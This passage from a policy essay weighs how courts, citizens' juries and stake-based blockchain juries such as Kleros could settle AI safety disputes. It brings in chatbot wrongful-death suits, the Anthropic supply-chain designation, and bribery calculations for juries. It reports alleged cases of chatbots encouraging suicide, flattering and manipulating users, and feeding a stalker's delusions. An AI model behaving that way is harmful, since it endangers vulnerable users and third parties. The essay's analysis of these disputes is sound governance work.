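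Both studies are more than 20 years old, and real judges also hear from opposing lawyers, who have a strong incentive to point out a missing control group. But in 2023, when the federal courts' rule-makers amended Rule 702, they explained that many judges had wrongly left questions about the reliability of an expert's opinion to the jury. An AI benchmark is less familiar than a psychology experiment, so there is little reason to expect judges to screen it better.

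Most of the cases against OpenAI described here are in state courts, which have their own rules. California judges also have to exclude speculative expert opinions, so the same difficulties would arise there.

Rule 706 also lets federal judges appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides can question and whose fee they usually share. Judges seldom use it. Cecil and Willging found in *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993) that only about a fifth of the 431 federal trial judges who answered their survey had ever appointed one, although most thought such experts could be useful. Judges said that few cases needed one and that they preferred to let the two sides present their own evidence.

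The best-known appointment came in the litigation over silicone breast implants. In 1996 a federal judge, Sam Pointer, named four scientists to review whether the implants caused diseases of the immune system. They reported in 1998 that the evidence did not support the claim, and a committee of the US Institute of Medicine reached the same conclusion in 1999. The panel appears to have been right, but its report came too late for the manufacturer Dow Corning, which had filed for bankruptcy in 1995 because of the lawsuits.

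A similar panel could help a court with a dispute about what an AI model can do. But Cecil and Willging found that the outcome of a case almost always agreed with the appointed expert's advice, so a panel would concentrate influence in its members. The judge would also have to choose them from the same small group of evaluators, who rely on developers for access.

### What the chatbot cases have settled

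Families who blame chatbots for a death or a mental health crisis have brought most of the private suits related to AI safety. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first to attract wide attention. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida that October.

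In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US constitution. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling does not bind other judges and did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

No jury decided those points, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms. The agreement came nearly 15 months after the case began and almost two years after the death. The case's main lasting result is an early ruling that a chatbot app can be a product.

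The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California court that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had rushed GPT-4o, the model involved, to market. OpenAI denied responsibility in November and argued that Raine had misused the service. The same month, MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reported further claims, including wrongful death, on behalf of teenagers and adults. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously flattering and manipulative.

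Later cases have widened the range of alleged harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports a woman's claim that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. She was not the user, so a court may have to decide whether a developer owes a duty of care to people its users endanger. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into a week. This allegation is similar to the disputes over safety frameworks, and discovery could produce the testing records. But the complaint dates from June 2026, 25 months after the model's release.

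Barmann reported in November that OpenAI still faced suits over delusions and suicides. Several major questions therefore remain open, above all how to prove that a conversation caused a death when the person may have had other serious problems. Developers may respond to a lawsuit long before courts answer these questions. Character.AI, for example, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while Garcia's case was still pending, although regulators were also putting pressure on the company.

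### Verdicts, settlements and appeals

Settlements like Garcia's are normal. *The Vanishing Trial* (Galanter, 2004) found that the share of federal civil cases ending in a trial fell from 11.5% in 1962 to 1.8% in 2002. A settlement can compensate a family years before a final judgment would, but it leaves the public without a finding of fact, and documents the company handed over may stay confidential. Other developers learn that a lawsuit can be expensive, but not which safeguards would have been enough.

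Private claimants also have less money than the companies they sue. Lawyers who take a share of the winnings let families sue, but they have little reason to accept a case where the risk was grave but nobody was hurt. State attorneys general can bring that kind of case, but they are usually elected politicians with limited budgets and their own reasons for choosing one target over another. Only one official can enforce SB 53's penalties, so a developer that wants to avoid them has only one office to persuade.

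If a claimant wins, a court can award damages, impose penalties or issue an injunction, which orders the defendant to do something or stop doing it. For example, a judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests from the internet and fine the company if it disobeyed. In urgent cases, a judge can issue a temporary injunction before the trial. To get one, the claimant has to show that it has a good chance of winning and that waiting would do more harm than acting.

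The losing side can appeal. Appeal courts usually accept the trial court's findings of fact unless the evidence plainly fails to support them, but they decide questions of law for themselves. A mistaken reading of a safety framework would therefore be easier to correct than a mistaken finding about what a model can do.

Appeals add years to a case. The closest large precedent for Bonta's nuisance claim is a California case against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. Local governments sued in 2000. A judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion in 2014, an appeals court narrowed the order in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A remedy after 19 years could still protect some children because lead paint stays on walls for decades, but an AI model may be obsolete within one or two years, long before a case like this ends.

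Compensation works even less well for catastrophes, so a court that acts only afterwards can do little. If a company with $100 billion in assets causes $1 trillion in damage, it can pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint, Anthropic told investors in November that the harm from an AI catastrophe might be more than the whole insurance industry could underwrite.

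### When the government has already decided

Courts also review officials' decisions. The dispute between the US Department of Defense and the AI developer Anthropic shows how much the result can depend on which law the court applies. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps its products out of certain government contracts.

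In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one government designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

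The two rulings conflict less than they appear to because the courts considered different questions. The California court considered why the government had acted. Officials may not punish a company for its opinions, even if they could have found a lawful reason to drop it. The appeals court's ruling depended on whether the government had a sufficient security reason. Neither court had to decide for itself whether using Claude was safe.

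Judges often leave technical and security questions to officials, a practice known as deference. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. They still usually accept its factual and technical judgments if it considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation. In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Judges are also reluctant to question military and security decisions, partly because officials may have secret information and are accountable to voters.

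If courts deferred to a federal agency, it would be hard for a developer to overturn the agency's order against a dangerous model, and equally hard for a watchdog to overturn the approval of one. The accuracy of the verdict would depend mostly on the agency and its experts.

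## Juries drawn by lot from the public

Juries give the decision to members of the public, whereas judges who defer to an agency leave it with officials and their experts. A trial jury hears one case, and its verdict binds the parties. A citizens' jury, or its larger version, the citizens' assembly, usually spends several days on a question of public policy and gives advice that a government can reject. Researchers have studied the accuracy of trial juries for decades but know much less about whether citizens' juries reach good answers.

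### From the pool to the verdict

An American court usually summons potential trial jurors at random from a pool such as the registered voters and licensed drivers in its district, whereas some blockchain services draw jurors only from people who have staked money. The law requires anyone the court summons to appear, though the judge can excuse some people and the lawyers can reject others. The jurors hear the evidence that the judge allows, then discuss the case in private and vote.

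Jurors normally give no reasons for their verdicts. If a jury had decided the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, other developers would have learned who won but not how to read the disputed safeguards entry. A judge can reduce this problem by having the jury answer specific questions.

Citizens' juries rely on volunteers. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė (2020) examined more than 280 citizens' juries, assemblies and similar bodies for the OECD in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*. In the most common method, organisers invite thousands of people at random. From those who volunteer, they draw a panel that roughly matches the population in age, gender, location, and income or education. The organisers write the briefing and pick the experts, whom the members question. In about a third of cases, members could also request information and invite speakers themselves. The members then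 try to agree on recommendations.

Citizens' juries can take months to prepare and run, though a standing panel could work faster. The average jury met for about four days spread over five weeks, and half of the organisers who reported their preparation time had needed at least 12 weeks. With 12 weeks of preparation and five weeks of meetings, a jury called on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex would have reported in early June, four months later.

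The OECD report also reproduces advice against giving such bodies certain issues, including those that are purely technical, need only a yes-or-no answer, or require an immediate response. A dispute over what an AI model can do may have all three features. The same advice is to use these bodies for choices with no clear right answer, so a citizens' jury is better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable.

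### How often trial juries are right

Kalven and Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966) is still the best-known study of trial juries. It compared jury verdicts in 3,576 criminal trials from the 1950s with the verdicts the judges said they would have reached. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005) repeated the comparison in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, using 318 trials from four American cities and counties. Both studies counted half of the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals.

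| | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Judge and jury both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| **Total agreement** | **78%** | **75%** |

In most disagreements in both periods, the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted. Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that juries generally require stronger evidence than judges do. The researchers found little sign that complicated evidence or law caused the disagreements. That is mildly encouraging for technical disputes, although few criminal trials involve anything as technical as a system card. If juries in AI disputes were equally demanding, they would tend to favour the side without the burden of proof, usually the developer.

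Kalven and Zeisel also looked at why judges and juries disagreed. According to the encyclopedia article *Jury*, the disagreement was only about the facts in 34% of these cases, only about values in 21%, and about both in 45%, so values played a part in two-thirds of them. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) explains the theory behind this, which is that jurors feel free to follow their own sense of justice when the evidence is close. This tendency would be a fault in deciding whether an AI agent broke into a company's systems, but much less of one in deciding how much risk the public should bear.

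A jury that agrees with the judge may still be wrong, because the judge may be wrong too. Judges and juries would also often agree by chance, since both convict most defendants. Spencer (2006) calculated in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* that they would agree 62% of the time even if their verdicts in individual cases were unrelated.

Spencer showed how to estimate accuracy without knowing who was guilty. If judge and jury are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

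agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Excluding deadlocked juries, judges and juries agree in 77% of cases in the newer data, which puts p, the chance that either is right, at about 87%. The older data put p at 89%. The equation also has a second solution, in which judges and juries are right only 13% of the time, and the agreement rate alone cannot rule it out.

Even 87% is probably too high, because judge and jury see the same evidence and can make the same mistake. Suppose a misleading witness or a missing document leads both to the wrong verdict in 15% of cases. If they agree in 77% of cases, both are right in 62%. If the jury is right in half of the 23% where they disagree, its accuracy is about 74%.

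Using stronger assumptions, Spencer also estimated that juries convicted 25% of defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 14% of those who were guilty. The first figure is especially uncertain, with a standard error of 7 percentage points. The 318 trials were not a random sample even of trials in the four places they came from, so none of these figures is a forecast for AI cases.

Mock-trial experiments test how people handle scientific evidence. In *Science in the Jury Box* (2011), Hans, Kaye and colleagues showed 480 people from a jury pool a videotaped trial with disputed DNA evidence. Most understood it moderately well, and those who had taken more mathematics and science courses did better. People find it harder to notice a badly designed study. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) gave 248 people eligible for jury service an expert's description of a study, some versions of which had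 a serious flaw. The participants rated the study lower when it lacked a control group, but not when it had either of two other flaws. This is a reason to make sure that an opposing expert points out the flaws in an AI benchmark. It is not a strong reason to prefer a judge, because Florida judges who took a similar test did no better.

Citizens' assemblies have no comparable record. In *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026) conclude there is no evidence yet that assemblies reliably improve outcomes.

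### Who agrees to serve

The share of people who accept an invitation to a citizens' assembly, often put at under 10%, depends on what is counted. For a Finnish panel on COVID-19 restrictions, Leino, Kulha and colleagues sent postcards to 6,000 randomly selected residents, offering €75 for a weekend of online discussion (*Expert hearings in mini-publics*, 2022). Of these residents, 261 (4.4%) filled in the survey, 163 (2.7%) volunteered, and 70 (1.2%) stayed to the end.

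Acceptance rates can change, and the blog post *Low acceptance rate as an anti-democratic excuse* (2023) objects to treating low ones as inevitable. The Finnish organisers did not promise participants any influence on policy, which gave people little reason to give up a weekend. Jacquet interviewed people who had declined for *Explaining Non-participation in Deliberative Mini-publics*. Some were busy or disliked public meetings, some thought they had nothing to contribute, and some expected politicians to ignore the result. A jury whose verdict could delay an AI release might therefore attract more people than one that only wrote a report.

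None of the three bodies Jacquet studied offered payment. In the OECD's data, 44% of organisers paid members, 13% covered only transport or other expenses, and 43% offered nothing. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė cite evidence that payment brings in more young people and people on low incomes, but they had no data of their own on who responded. The Finnish case shows that a modest payment does not guarantee a high response.

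The people who accept also differ from those who decline. University graduates were strongly overrepresented in the Finnish panel. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* reports the same for Lisbon's assembly, which did not balance its membership and drew too many white-collar workers. Other differences are harder to see. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in an Austrian experiment differed from the population in how much control they believed they had over their own lives.

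The most important difference between volunteers for an AI jury and the wider public might be their attitudes to AI. People who fear the technology or work with it have more reason to volunteer. Climate Assembly UK faced a similar problem in 2020, so it asked volunteers how worried they were about climate change and matched the panel to the public on that too. An AI jury could do the same, though Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė warn that critics may see such adjustments as an attempt to rig the result.

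### Balancing the panel fairly

Matching a panel to the population makes some volunteers more likely to serve than others. Suppose half of all adults have a degree, but 80 of 100 volunteers do. A balanced panel of 20 needs ten people from each group. Each volunteer without a degree then has a 50% chance of selection, compared with 12.5% for each graduate.

When organisers balance several characteristics at once, many different panels may satisfy the quotas, and the method of choosing among them affects each volunteer's chance of selection. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm called LEXIMIN, which builds a list of panels that meet every quota and gives each a probability. It sets these probabilities to make the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. A random draw using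 these probabilities then picks the panel.

For example, ten people volunteer for a panel of two, which must have one woman and one man, and exactly one member with a degree. Of the 17 valid pairs, 16 combine a woman with a degree and a man without one. The remaining pair is the only woman without a degree and the only man with one.

| Volunteers | Number | Chance if all 17 pairs are equally likely | Chance under LEXIMIN |
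|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a degree | 4 | 23.5% | 20% |
| Men without a degree | 4 | 23.5% | 20% |
| Woman without a degree | 1 | 5.9% | 20% |
| Man with a degree | 1 | 5.9% | 20% |

LEXIMIN gives the rare pair a probability of 20% and divides the other 80% among the 16 common pairs. This makes everyone's chances equal, but quotas usually prevent that in real assemblies. The assembly with the most volunteers that Flanigan and colleagues examined had 1,727 people for 110 places, so equal chances would have been 6.4%. An older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%.

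*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that volunteers can improve their chances under LEXIMIN by lying about themselves, because the algorithm raises low chances without limiting high ones. In the example with 100 volunteers, a graduate who claimed to have no degree would raise their chance from 12.5% to 48%. This weakness could matter in a dispute with a rich developer. Organisers can ask for proof of some characteristics, but not of an attitude to AI.

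LEXIMIN also draws from a short list of panels, so some volunteers nearly always serve together. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) instead makes every valid panel equally likely, as in the third column of the table. This makes the draw less predictable but volunteers' chances of being picked less equal. The paper also offers a version that keeps each volunteer's chance at a chosen level and makes the draw as random as those chances allow.

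Even a fair draw can produce a small jury that differs from the public by chance. Suppose 40% of people would accept a certain AI risk after hearing the evidence. If jurors voted independently, a majority of a 12-person jury would accept it about 16% of the time. The figure falls to about 4% for a jury of 60 and 0.5% for one of 150. This is a strong argument for using large juries to decide questions about acceptable risk.

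### Citizens' panels on AI

Governments, researchers and companies have held panels on AI, though most have dealt with general policy. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes the two that came closest to a safety question, a pair of British juries held in 2019. A publicly funded patient-safety research centre and the UK's data protection regulator commissioned them. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days to consider whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. In the medical examples, such as diagnosing strokes, jurors generally preferred accuracy. In recruitment and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight. The regulator drew on the results in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions. The systems were hypothetical and the organisers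 supplied the accuracy figures, so the jurors had to judge only the trade-off.

In 2024 the Belgian government, which then held the presidency of the EU's Council, brought together 60 people drawn by lot to discuss how Europe should handle AI. They met over three weekends and gave the government non-binding recommendations. A German panel on disinformation the same year also considered online comments from thousands of people, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026).

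Companies have sponsored similar exercises. In 2023 Meta worked with Stanford University on a forum about AI chatbots, which had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Researchers surveyed participants before and after the discussions instead of seeking a joint verdict. Most participants in each country accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to AI. Meta chose the subject and remained free to ignore the answers. In June 2025 Stanford announced another forum, on AI agents, with several companies including Meta.

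The most ambitious plans from 2026 have not yet produced a verdict. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a worldwide citizens' assembly, independent of AI developers and national governments, to help set the pace of AI development. They argue that evaluators who work by invitation and use the developers' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival company or country. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign aims to bring such assemblies into international negotiations. California launched a public consultation on AI in May, but it was open to every resident (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026). People with strong views could therefore choose to take part, and a draw by lot is meant to limit this self-selection.

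None of these panels judged whether a particular AI system was safe enough, and no other citizens' jury appears to have done so. A federal trial jury in Miami came closer in August 2025, when it found that Tesla's driver-assistance software, Autopilot, was defective and had contributed to a fatal crash. It assigned the company a third of the blame, and Tesla's share of the damages came to about $243 million. But the verdict came six years after the crash.

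Advisory panels can still affect policy. The OECD researchers found information on what happened next in 55 cases. In 76% of those cases, public authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in 11% they carried out none. Authorities that ignored a panel may have been less likely to publish what they did, so the true rate is probably lower. A recommendation to build a park is also easier to carry out than one to delay a product worth billions of dollars.

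### Influence through the question, the briefing and the experts

A developer cannot bribe jurors before the draw, because nobody knows who they will be. That protection ends once the organiser has drawn them. A citizens' jury that meets over five weeks gives a developer time to find the jurors, so the organiser may need to keep their names secret until the jury finishes. Courts can also punish anyone who tampers with a trial jury.

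It may be easier to influence what the jurors are asked. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a jury asked whether OpenAI had kept its commitments would have had to interpret the framework. If the question had instead been whether the model's remaining risk was acceptable, the jury might have cleared the company without considering those commitments. Whoever writes the briefing can have a similar effect by choosing which tests to include.

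The Finnish panel was also an experiment on the influence of experts. Half of the 70 participants questioned two health experts on the first day and a legal expert and a social scientist on the second. The other half heard them in the opposite order. The group that heard the health experts first became more favourable to binding restrictions by 0.46 points on a five-point scale, then moved back by 0.63 points the next day after hearing the other pair. The order had no clear effect on final opinions.

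Leino and colleagues take this as evidence against domination by experts. But all participants eventually heard both sides, so the experiment is weak evidence of what happens when an organiser presents only one. The temporary shift suggests that a one-sided briefing could change opinions, though it appeared in only one of several measures and the groups were small.

A citizens' commission in Michigan shows what can go wrong when a randomly selected body has binding power. In 2018 the state's voters gave it the final say over electoral district boundaries. The selection process excluded political insiders and included three random draws from applicants. In *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?*, Bagenstos (2026), who helped draft the reform, considers the first round of maps an overall success because they treated the parties fairly. But a federal court struck down several districts around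 Detroit as unconstitutional racial gerrymanders.

The commissioners had followed their voting rights experts against their own judgment and over the objections of Detroit residents. The experts had wrongly told them to keep the Black share of the voting-age population between 35% and 45%. The reform had carefully limited the influence of politicians but not that of experts, and the commission had hired only one outside voting rights lawyer. Bagenstos recommends that commissioners hear conflicting legal advice and learn to resolve the differences themselves.

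A jury on AI safety would depend on experts at least as much as juries on other subjects do, and many of the best-qualified experts need developers' permission to do their work. The usual safeguards are to let each side choose some of the witnesses, have a group whose members hold opposing views approve the briefing, publish all the material, and let jurors call their own witnesses. The funder should have no say in any of this.

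These safeguards work only if the other side has evidence to present. A trial jury can benefit from the court's power to demand a developer's records. A citizens' jury would have to rely on whatever the company chose to release, unless a law gave its organiser the same power.

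## Procedures that combine stake, random selection and expertise

An organiser can also draw jurors by lot from people who have staked money, instead of from the general public. Kleros, a dispute service on the Ethereum blockchain, has done this since 2019. Schuh's Accord, a design published in October 2026, works similarly.

### How Kleros and Accord reach a verdict

People who want to serve as Kleros jurors lock up tokens called PNK in a court for a particular subject, such as insurance or software development. As Lesaege, George and Ast explain in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (2021), the software draws tokens at random, so a juror's chance of selection is proportional to their stake. A juror whose tokens are drawn twice gets two votes. The jurors read the evidence and vote, usually by a two-stage secret ballot like UMA's, though some courts allow public votes.

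Anyone unhappy with the result can pay for an appeal to a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one. A case that began with three jurors can go to seven, then 15, then 31. After enough appeals, it moves to a more general court with more jurors, who are less specialised. Jurors in any round who voted for the final ruling earn fees and share the deposits of those who did not.

Schuh kept these incentives in Accord but gave each drawn juror one vote and capped panels at 31 jurors. The creator of a juror pool can restrict it to people with a credential from a chosen issuer, such as a professional society. In Schuh's hypothetical example, three jurors settle a $2,000 dispute over freelance work in about four days for $15 in fees. Schuh tested the design with calculations and simulations, not real disputes.

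Accord can send encrypted evidence only to the drawn jurors. This could be useful in AI safety disputes, because a developer could show confidential records to a few people without publishing them. But the system cannot force a developer to hand over records or stop a juror from leaking them.

Deposits are meant to make jurors study the case. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) points out that jurors on a fixed fee could simply vote at random. Lesaege and colleagues calculate how large the deposit must be to prevent this. Suppose careful jurors match the final ruling with probability p, and a lazy juror who always votes for the usual winner matches it with probability t. On a panel of M jurors, with a fee f and a deposit D, the lazy juror loses money on average if

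(f + D) × (t/p) × (1 − (1 − p)ᴹ) < D.

In an early Kleros trial, jurors decided whether pictures showed a "doge", a dog from an internet joke. About 70% of the votes were for "not doge", according to Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3*. If t is 70%, p is 90% and there are three jurors, the deposit must be at least 3.5 times the fee. On a harder question, where careful jurors match the ruling only 75% of the time (p is 75%), the deposit must be more than 11 times the fee. A dispute over what an AI model can do might well be that hard. A deposit large enough to deter lazy jurors could then also deter honest specialists, who would lose it in a quarter of cases.

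Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, objects to any payment to jurors for agreeing with each other. Parties usually settle when the answer is obvious, so the cases that reach a jury tend to lack a clear focal point. Jurors may then converge on a shared prejudice or misconception. The argument is strong for questions such as what OpenAI's safeguards table required, but weaker where a party disputes a clear case to gain time, as a developer might.

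Hochgürtel also concludes that these verdicts are not arbitral awards, which courts in more than 170 jurisdictions can enforce under a 1958 treaty. If courts agree, a developer that lost could ignore the verdict unless it had locked up money beforehand or a separate law made the verdict binding.

### What the random draw adds

Suppose an attacker holds a fraction q of the stake, every other juror votes honestly and correctly, and each seat is an independent draw. The formula from Condorcet's jury theorem, with q in place of p, then gives the attacker's chance of winning a majority of the seats.

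With 25% of the stake and three seats, this is 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or 15.6%.

| Seats on the panel | Attacker has 25% of the stake | Attacker has 40% | Attacker has 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.6% | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 7.1% | 29% | 71% |
| 15 | 1.7% | 21% | 79% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 13% | 87% |

A random draw helps an attacker who holds 25% of the stake. The attacker would always lose if every staker voted and a simple majority decided, but would win nearly one case in six with three-seat panels.

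The draw also means only a few people have to read each case, so the service can afford to pay them properly. A briber cannot know whom to approach until the draw is made. Appeals remove most of the attacker's extra chance of winning, because if the losing side always appeals, only the 31-seat panel's verdict counts.

However, appeals are expensive. In Accord, the three appeals require payments of 15, 31 and 63 times the fee for one juror. If each juror's fee for reading a system card and the related evidence were $2,000, a party that paid for all three appeals would need $218,000, though it would get almost half of that back. A large developer could easily afford this, but a small watchdog might be unable to. Kleros lets outsiders fund an appeal in return for a share of the losing side's deposit, which would help a watchdog with a strong case.

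Accord's rule of one vote per juror is not clearly fairer than Kleros's, because it applies to blockchain accounts, and one person can have many. Kleros found in its research on juror selection that the rule can even help an attacker, because a large honest holder can be drawn only once. Suppose three honest people each hold 25% of the stake in one account, and an attacker spreads the remaining 25% over many accounts. The attacker's chance of winning a three-seat panel rises from 15.6% to 20.8%. On a seven-seat panel, the honest jurors can fill only three seats, so the attacker is certain to win. The honest holders could protect themselves by splitting their stakes too, or the pool could require proof that each account belongs to a different person.

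### Bribes, silence and majorities

After the draw, anyone can see which accounts are on the panel, and jurors can prove to a briber how they voted, as UMA's voters can. Schuh calculates that a briber who has to win all four panels must buy 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 votes. With the $5 fee and a $200 penalty for each juror, as in the freelance example, those votes would cost about $6,150.

A briber could do it for less, about $3,500 in total, by losing the first three rounds, paying for the appeals and buying only 16 votes on the last panel. With fees of $2,000 and penalties of $10,000, the 16 votes would cost $192,000, which is less than two hours' revenue for a developer whose model would earn $1 billion in its first year.

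Even these figures may be too high. Andrew Miller's bribe, which the briber owes only if it fails, works here too, because jurors on the last panel who take it and win lose nothing. Earlier panels are also vulnerable, because a juror who expects an appeal knows that their vote will not decide the case and is always better off accepting, according to Kleros' *cryptoeconomic deep dive doges on trial*. Kleros makes the bribe harder to finance, because a lone honest juror whose view prevails on appeal collects everyone else's deposit, and the briber must be able to offer more than that. The briber could also pay the other party not to appeal, as Schuh acknowledges.

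An attacker who only wants to prevent a verdict can have jurors stay silent. Accord needs votes from two-thirds of a panel, so three silent jurors out of seven are enough to force a new draw. After three failed draws, the case ends without a ruling. On a seven-seat panel, someone with 25% of the stake would block a ruling this way 1.4% of the time, but someone with 40% would succeed about 20% of the time. Each silent juror pays a penalty, but a developer accused of breaking a commitment might consider that worth paying to avoid a ruling.

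Larger panels help an attacker who holds most of the stake, as the last column of the table shows. Kleros's final defence is for honest users to copy the whole system and abandon the version in which the attacker holds tokens. Accord has no such defence, but each pool can use a different token, so capturing one pool does not capture the others.

Credentials could keep unqualified attackers out, but they give power to whoever issues them and shrink the pool of jurors. If only 60 people qualified as evaluators of advanced AI, a 31-seat panel would include more than half of them. A briber would then know most of the likely jurors in advance.

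### Kleros's record

Kleros had settled more than 1,500 disputes by March 2023, according to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023), while Aragon Court, which worked in much the same way, had settled fewer than 50. Kleros reported in its 2026 update that its court for deciding whether entries belong on public lists had heard 508 disputes, 235 of them in 2025. Jurors had also decided nearly 120 customer complaints against Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, and a few small consumer and neighbourhood disputes for local authorities in Argentina.

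These numbers show that people use the service, but they don't show that its verdicts are right. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had studied Kleros's error rate, so the claim that jurors converge on the truth remained a conjecture.

The share of PNK tokens locked up by jurors rose from 16.16% in 2021 to 35.72% in October 2025, according to a forum post on *KIP-66*, a programme that pays people to stake. A higher share makes a majority more expensive to buy, but it does not measure how many people hold the stake. *Decentralised Justice* (Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos, 2026) states, without giving figures, that people who can afford larger stakes often dominate the juror pools.

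The most specific claim about concentration dates from 2022, when a participant in one case accused a single developer of holding 25% of the stake in the courts. P2P Foundation's *Kleros* quotes Vitalik Buterin, who responded that nobody should have a 25% stake in a high-level court if the public is to trust it. He did not judge whether the accusation was true.

Kleros fines jurors who fail to reveal a vote at least as much as those who vote for the losing side. Its 2026 update does not report how often jurors are absent, so it is hard to tell whether the fine works.

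### Insurance against software attacks

The accusation about the 25% stake arose from an insurance claim. Such claims resemble disputes over AI incidents because, in both, someone has to decide whether an event happened and whether an agreed definition covers it. Unslashed sold insurance against failures of blockchain software. Kleros told jurors to accept a claim on these policies only if the claimant had suffered the alleged damage, a relevant policy covered it, and the damage and the cover were both at least as large as the claim.

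In that dispute, case 1170, the claimant had bought insurance on 1 April and suffered the loss later the same day, according to deepfivalue's *The Kleros experiment has failed*. Buterin described the case as a minor disagreement about language that became a scandal over who controlled the votes. deepfivalue, who was involved in the case and admits to being biased, complained that Kleros has no way to punish people who lie to jurors. A court could punish them for perjury or contempt.

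Nexus Mutual, which began selling cover in 2019, originally let its members decide claims by stake-weighted vote. In 2020 its members paid a little over $30,000 after an attack on the lending service bZx. Analysts had found that a safety check in the code failed to run, though the attack at first looked like a clever trade that the software allowed. A month later, members rejected claims from people who had lost their collateral when prices crashed and another lender, MakerDAO, auctioned it for almost nothing. The policy covered faults in the code, and voters considered that the code had worked as written. In 2021 members approved about $2.4 million in claims after an attack on the investment service Yearn.

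Nexus Mutual's voters owned the fund that paid the claims. A member with 1% of the fund would have borne about $24,000 of the Yearn payout and so had a reason to vote against it. The payout suggests that this incentive did not always decide the vote, perhaps because an insurer that rejects valid claims soon loses its customers.

Sherlock audits and insures blockchain software. A committee of security experts decided claims first, and a customer who disagreed could appeal to UMA's token holders. This order makes sense when most claims need technical knowledge and few are contested, but appeals send the hardest cases from specialists to people who may have no relevant expertise. In March 2023 an attacker took nearly $200 million from the lending service Euler through a flaw that a Sherlock audit had missed. Sherlock approved a claim of $4.5 million and paid $3.3 million of it within days, although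 approving the claim drew attention to its own mistake.

Blockchain transactions are public, so when insured software is attacked, experts can usually reconstruct the attack within days, and most of the remaining disagreement is about the policy's wording. An adjudicator of AI safety disputes would lack such public records. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, OpenAI held most of the relevant records.

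### Language models as jurors

AI models can read evidence far more cheaply than human jurors. Three members of Kleros tested how language models would decide real cases by giving them 99 of the Lemon complaints, with the same instructions and rules the human jurors received. They described the results in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*.

| Model | Cases won by the customer | Cases won by Lemon |
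|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

Opus 4.7 came closer than ChatGPT to the human jurors' overall results. The article does not report how often either model agreed with the jurors on individual cases, and two adjudicators can each favour 14 customers without choosing the same 14. Agreement with the jurors also does not establish accuracy, because nobody knows how many of their verdicts were right.

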